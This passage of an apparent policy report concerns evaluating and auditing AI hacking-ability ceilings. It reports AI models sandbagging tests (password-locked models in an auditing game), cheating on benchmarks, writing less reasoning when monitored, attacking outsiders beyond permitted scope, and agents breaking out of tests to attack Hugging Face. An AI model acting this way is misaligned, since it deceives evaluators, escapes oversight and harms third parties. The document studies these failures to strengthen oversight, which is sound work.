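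Refusals are also hard to identify. For Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) identifies them by searching for phrases of apology, inability or policy in turns where the model issues no command. The first match can end the run, which then usually counts as a failure. A rule like this could misclassify a remark about a failed login as a refusal. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), which also tests cybersecurity agents, uses a stricter definition under which a keyword, a technical failure or an early finish is not enough to establish a refusal.

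The wording of a task may also affect how models respond. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems. Models refused 12.2% of requests overall, including 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The requests were for help with defence, so these rates do not apply to hacking tests, but they suggest that two evaluators could get different scores by describing the same task differently.

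The simplest remedy for refusals is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In June, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR tested it on software tasks, not hacking (METR 2026). If a developer trains a model to stop refusing but targets only open refusals, the model may learn to underperform without saying so.

### Sandbagging

A sandbagging model's test results look like those of a model that can't do the task. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model can fail on purpose every time.

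No public report appears to show a frontier model sandbagging a hacking test. Most of the known misbehaviour in these tests is cheating, and a model that breaks rules to get a higher score is probably not sandbagging. But the absence of known cases is reassuring only if evaluators would notice sandbagging, and the best experiment on this suggests that they often would not.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams against each other. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that it had the hidden ability, each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag but could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three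 or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 of the five correctly on average. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. These results do not give a reliable detection rate, because the project used one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice game.

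Training on a single correct example from the test in question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had hidden its ability. This matters less for setting a ceiling, because an evaluator can use the higher score whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

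This training may be harder to apply to hacking. Examples from tests on which the models were not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training against refusals, so the evaluator needs a correct solution from the same kind of test. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, but a developer testing the strongest model has no such source. ExploitGym also lacks reference solutions for many of its tasks. The evaluator could train the model on an easier task that someone has solved, though the experiment does not show that this would reveal ability the model hides only on the hardest tasks. The games also used questions with clear answers instead of long attacks. The sandbagging was artificial, and the training might not work on a model that underperformed without being set up to do so.

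Evaluators can also look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this reasoning, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. To test this method, researchers give a model a reason to answer questions wrongly and see whether a monitor notices. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, some of them on cybersecurity. In the same type of test, Reflection AI found that a monitor could detect Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. The comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, sandbagged too rarely for Reflection to calculate a score. Even the cybersecurity questions differ greatly from a hacking run, in which a model could fail by overlooking one clue among thousands of lines of output.

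Written reasoning may also become less revealing, because a model that can reason more without writing has less need to write down a plan to fail a test deliberately. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. 凤凰网科技 also cites an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

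The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to draw out models' abilities in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026). Training models on correct examples looks like the best-supported way to do that, given the results of the auditing games.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is now very common in some tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by staying within its instructions. The figure is not about hacking scores, and it doesn't show whether the model acted on that possibility.

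Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. Its analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

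A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

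peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a related but tentative result from a task that tempts models to cheat. One added line, saying that the benchmark measured behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. A similar effect in a hacking test would reduce the number of false passes, but neither of these experiments involved hacking.

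The closest evidence comes from AISI's investigation of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when the models did not try, the main reason given in their reasoning.

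| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

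These percentages measure forbidden actions, not hacking ability, but they show that we can learn little from a zero alone. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or out of bounds, which doesn't show whether it could have carried out the attack.

Beliefs about the test could distort these results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack someone it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real outsiders.

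A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may instead hold back. This suspicion appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It appeared much more often in runs of Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that Mythos 5 attacked people because it believed they were not real. The researchers recreated the July run with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still kept attacking in every sample when it resumed the task. After the researchers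 added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", adopting whatever conclusion let it continue. If so, its statements about a simulation were at least partly an excuse, and correcting its belief would not reliably change what it attempted. The models in Anthropic's own tests that mistook real systems for simulated ones may not all have done so for the same reason.

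Believing that a target is fake affects a model's willingness to attack more than its skill, because whether an exploit works doesn't depend on what the model believes. A model that attacks without hesitation therefore gives a better measure of the most it can do, which is what a ceiling requires, although its score may not predict how often it would attack a real company. An attacker could also trick a model into believing a real target is fake, so it would be unwise to discount successes that depended on that belief.

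A model's suspicions about a test are the greater danger to a ceiling because they can lower its score. A model that treats the task as a test of its restraint may avoid an aggressive but permitted attack, and one that treats its tool results as invented may stop looking for a flaw that exists. An evaluator could estimate the effect by giving a model the same hacking tasks with different descriptions of the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did for safety tests, and comparing the scores. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for hacking.

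## Who should audit the results

A developer that claims a ceiling for its model has usually chosen the tasks, run the tests and read the transcripts itself, and it often has a commercial reason to want a low score. Outsiders see only the published number, so they can't tell whether the scaffold was good or the verifier worked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a mixed record in other industries. Many developers do not even promise an internal check. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety policies of 12 companies, and seven scored zero on the use of internal auditors.

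### What an auditor needs

An auditor can confirm a floor by rerunning one successful attack. Checking a ceiling means finding out why hundreds of runs failed. If the bookshop evaluator reports 300 straight failures, the auditor needs:

- the model with safeguards off, in the same version she tested, because refusals would otherwise look like inability
- full transcripts, including those of the failed runs, which may reveal a broken tool or an impossible task
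- the verifier's code, to see whether it accepts a correct solution
- enough time and computing to repeat the runs, and then to try to beat them with a better scaffold or a larger token budget
- freedom to publish the findings, along with any limits the evaluator placed on the work.

METR has asked for more than this when outsiders investigate serious AI incidents. It wants investigators to be able to interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Both would also help auditors check a ceiling on hacking ability, because staff may know of a better scaffold that the official test left out, and the training data may contain solutions to the test's tasks. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

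Auditors rarely have long to test a model before its release. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July that outside testers used to get about five weeks with a new model and now sometimes get as little as five days (*AI's alarming new skill*). This is one person's account, and his company would benefit from longer tests, but a window that short would be a serious problem for the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve AISI's Zero Energy range was 42.6 hours. An auditor can start many runs at once, but has to see how they went before improving the scaffold and trying again. Five days is enough for only two rounds of that length, compared with 19 in five weeks.

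### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor would want to see. The transcript of a successful hacking run may contain a working exploit for an unfixed flaw. Test tasks become much less useful once they are public. A model without safeguards is dangerous if stolen, and every outside organisation with a copy is another place to steal it from. Training methods are valuable commercial secrets.

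Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, and they see this as a reason to have auditors. If the public can't see the evidence, someone it trusts has to examine it. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their networks. An AI developer could let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to the developer's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

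The timing of publication is harder to settle. OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors in September, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, and security researchers routinely agree to one. It makes less sense when the finding is that a model can do more than its developer said, because other people may be relying on the stated ceiling and the developer can correct it quickly.

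### Four kinds of auditor

The main candidates are the developer itself, a firm it hires, a government institute and a non-profit. Each has a serious weakness.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best | Has the most to gain from a convenient result | OpenAI's agents broke out of its tests |
| Hired firm (Irregular) | Depends on the contract | Specialises in hacking tests | Developers are its customers | Some of its test environments were wrongly connected to the internet |
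| Government institute (AISI, CAISI) | Depends on agreements with developers | AISI builds its own cyber ranges | Publicly funded, but answers to politicians | Models in AISI's tests acted against outsiders |
| Non-profit (METR, Redwood Research) | Negotiated case by case | Experienced in studying how models behave | Took no fee from OpenAI, but needs an invitation | Worked on OpenAI's premises |

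Irregular has published results that make its customers' models look dangerous, so its commercial ties have not kept it from reporting bad news. But it also wrote some of the tasks that Anthropic and Reflection AI use, so it is poorly placed to judge those tasks.

A more general problem is that developers can choose their auditors. Suppose a model is slightly above a threshold, and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly placing it below. A developer that consults three auditors and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting the answer it wants, even if all three are honest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing.

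AISI is probably the best choice to repeat a hacking test. It has its own ranges, reads transcripts by hand and says plainly when a result is only a lower bound. Developers don't pay for its work, though it depends on them for access to unreleased models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has shown similar care by searching its old records for cheating. Both belong to governments that want their countries' AI industries to succeed, so publishing a damaging result about a domestic company could be awkward.

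Security failures are a reason not to use AISI or Irregular as auditors, though developers have had such failures too. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August about out-of-bounds actions that AISI's staff had first noticed on 28 July. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on how quickly outside testers report such incidents, and Irregular is writing a paper on how to run cyber tests safely. AISI, one of the leading auditors, also asked METR to review its incident.

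METR and Redwood Research have less experience building hacking tests, but they have experience working out from transcripts what models did and why. METR has also persuaded competing companies to cooperate. For a report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report described 44 cases of AI agents knowingly doing something their users did not want.

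AISI or CAISI could sensibly repeat the test while a non-profit examines the developer's original records. The two tasks need different skills, and either might reveal a mistake in the other.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of outside scrutiny is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They were investigating an incident, not a claimed ceiling on hacking ability, but they needed many of the same things an auditor of such a claim would need: transcripts, computing power, time and the right to publish.

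Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data, which made six days in all, and METR published the report on 26 August. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000 at its normal prices, to analyse the records.

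OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw came from 7 July or later. That left out the agents' first unsanctioned messages in May and the later part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation was also limited to seven set questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

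Several important questions were outside the investigators' scope: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good.

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe its scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. One of the noted gaps concerns how the main model was trained and used.

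That model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident. An auditor could not check a ceiling under this restriction, because they could not test whether the model was able to exceed it.

The extra days made a large difference. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, they also received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader rule. To test how complete the collection was, they took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the run that produced each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

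An auditor of hacking scores could pick random entries from the developer's computing records and ask for the matching transcripts, to check whether the developer had left any runs out of its results.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

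Critics objected that the investigators were not independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and agreed the questions, and it had the right to redact and could decide whether to invite the same people back. Some critics praised the investigators' work but thought that an organisation hoping for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. One suggested the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model, since it investigates air crashes without needing the airline's permission.

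The investigators saw the arrangement more favourably. They thanked OpenAI's staff for their openness, and in a summary METR and Redwood said it set "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, but the report does not read like a favour to the company. It describes about 700 agents joining an attack that OpenAI had failed to notice, and it lists its own limitations at length. It also covers some things that OpenAI's account left out. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, but the outside report at least describes what the prompt told them to do. The report's findings about the week it covers therefore seem trustworthy, and the terms mainly limited which questions it could answer.

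### The dismissed researchers

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had done.

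The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

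Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is an auditor. But whoever is right, the uncertainty could make an employee hesitate to tell METR that a test used a poor scaffold, and METR would then never learn of the problem.

### Auditors inside the company

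In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Some terms of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI improve on those of the six-day investigation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how much weight to give a clean result.

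Other terms allow less access than an employee would have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, that rule may deter the employees with the most to report from contacting Apollo.

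OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

The programme also omits hacking ability from its subjects, which OpenAI describes as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These matter a great deal for a model that OpenAI already rates Critical, but studying them would not show whether OpenAI was right to rate an earlier model below Critical.

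### What laws and agreements require

Existing laws do more to make developers publish their safety policies than to make them accept outside tests. The European Union comes closest to requiring such tests. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving regulators its safety policy. Signatories also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test these models, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for a suitable evaluator but can't find one.

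California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to say how they use outside assessors, but does not make them use any. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a breach, and a vague policy is hard to break. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach based on published safety plans and incident reports.

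The US government has relied on a voluntary agreement. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments to AI safety practices on 29 September. Duball calls the agreement a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

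This could soon make outside audits normal among the largest American developers. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one or give it a narrow task. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

The Paris Call of 9 November is also voluntary. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating the leading models, with shared technical standards and tools. That would help auditors, who now have no agreed standard for elicitation or scoring. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. The call promises outside testing only "where appropriate"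 and sets no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A proposal for stronger audits

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for what an audit should involve. They define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.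 Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

These levels would make ceiling claims easier to interpret. "An auditor confirmed the result" might mean that someone read the company's summary, or that someone reran the test with a better scaffold. If the level were stated, readers would at least know how much of the evidence the auditor had seen firsthand.

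Under the plan, audit findings would also expire if their main assumptions stopped being true. For a hacking test, one such assumption would be that nobody has a clearly better scaffold than the auditor's.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and that policymakers protect good-faith auditors from legal action.

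Several people behind the plan work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from it. Few people can both draw out a model's hacking ability and contain it while they do so. If every developer needs an auditor within a few months, many audits may therefore be little more than paperwork, a danger acknowledged in the plan.

### Who checked the Firefox result

No outside audit of Anthropic's March exploit test appears to have been published. Mozilla examined the vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had reported and rated their severity, so the 22 flaws have independent support, but it did not check whether Claude could exploit them. Anthropic's own researchers analyzed one of the two successful exploits by hand.

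The model's poor results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench support the general conclusion, but they can't confirm the figure of two successes in about 350 runs.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have reviewed the final verifier, the hints, the token budgets or the transcripts of the roughly 348 failed runs. An auditor should read all of those transcripts rather than a sample, because only two successes were recorded, and finding three more among the runs marked as failures would more than double the total.

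An auditor would learn more by giving the model a better scaffold or a larger token budget than by repeating the test exactly. If the true success rate were two in 350, a second set of 350 runs would produce zero to four successes about 95% of the time, so an auditor who got none or four would have no grounds for saying that Anthropic had miscounted. With the better scaffold or larger budget, the auditor could see whether the count rose well above four.

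Cost is a minor obstacle. The original campaign cost about $4,000, and giving every run ten times as many tokens might raise that to around $40,000. That is a tenth of the cost of the computing METR and Redwood used in six days at OpenAI. The auditor would still need Anthropic to provide the verifier, the transcripts and a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards, and no American law requires the company to do so.
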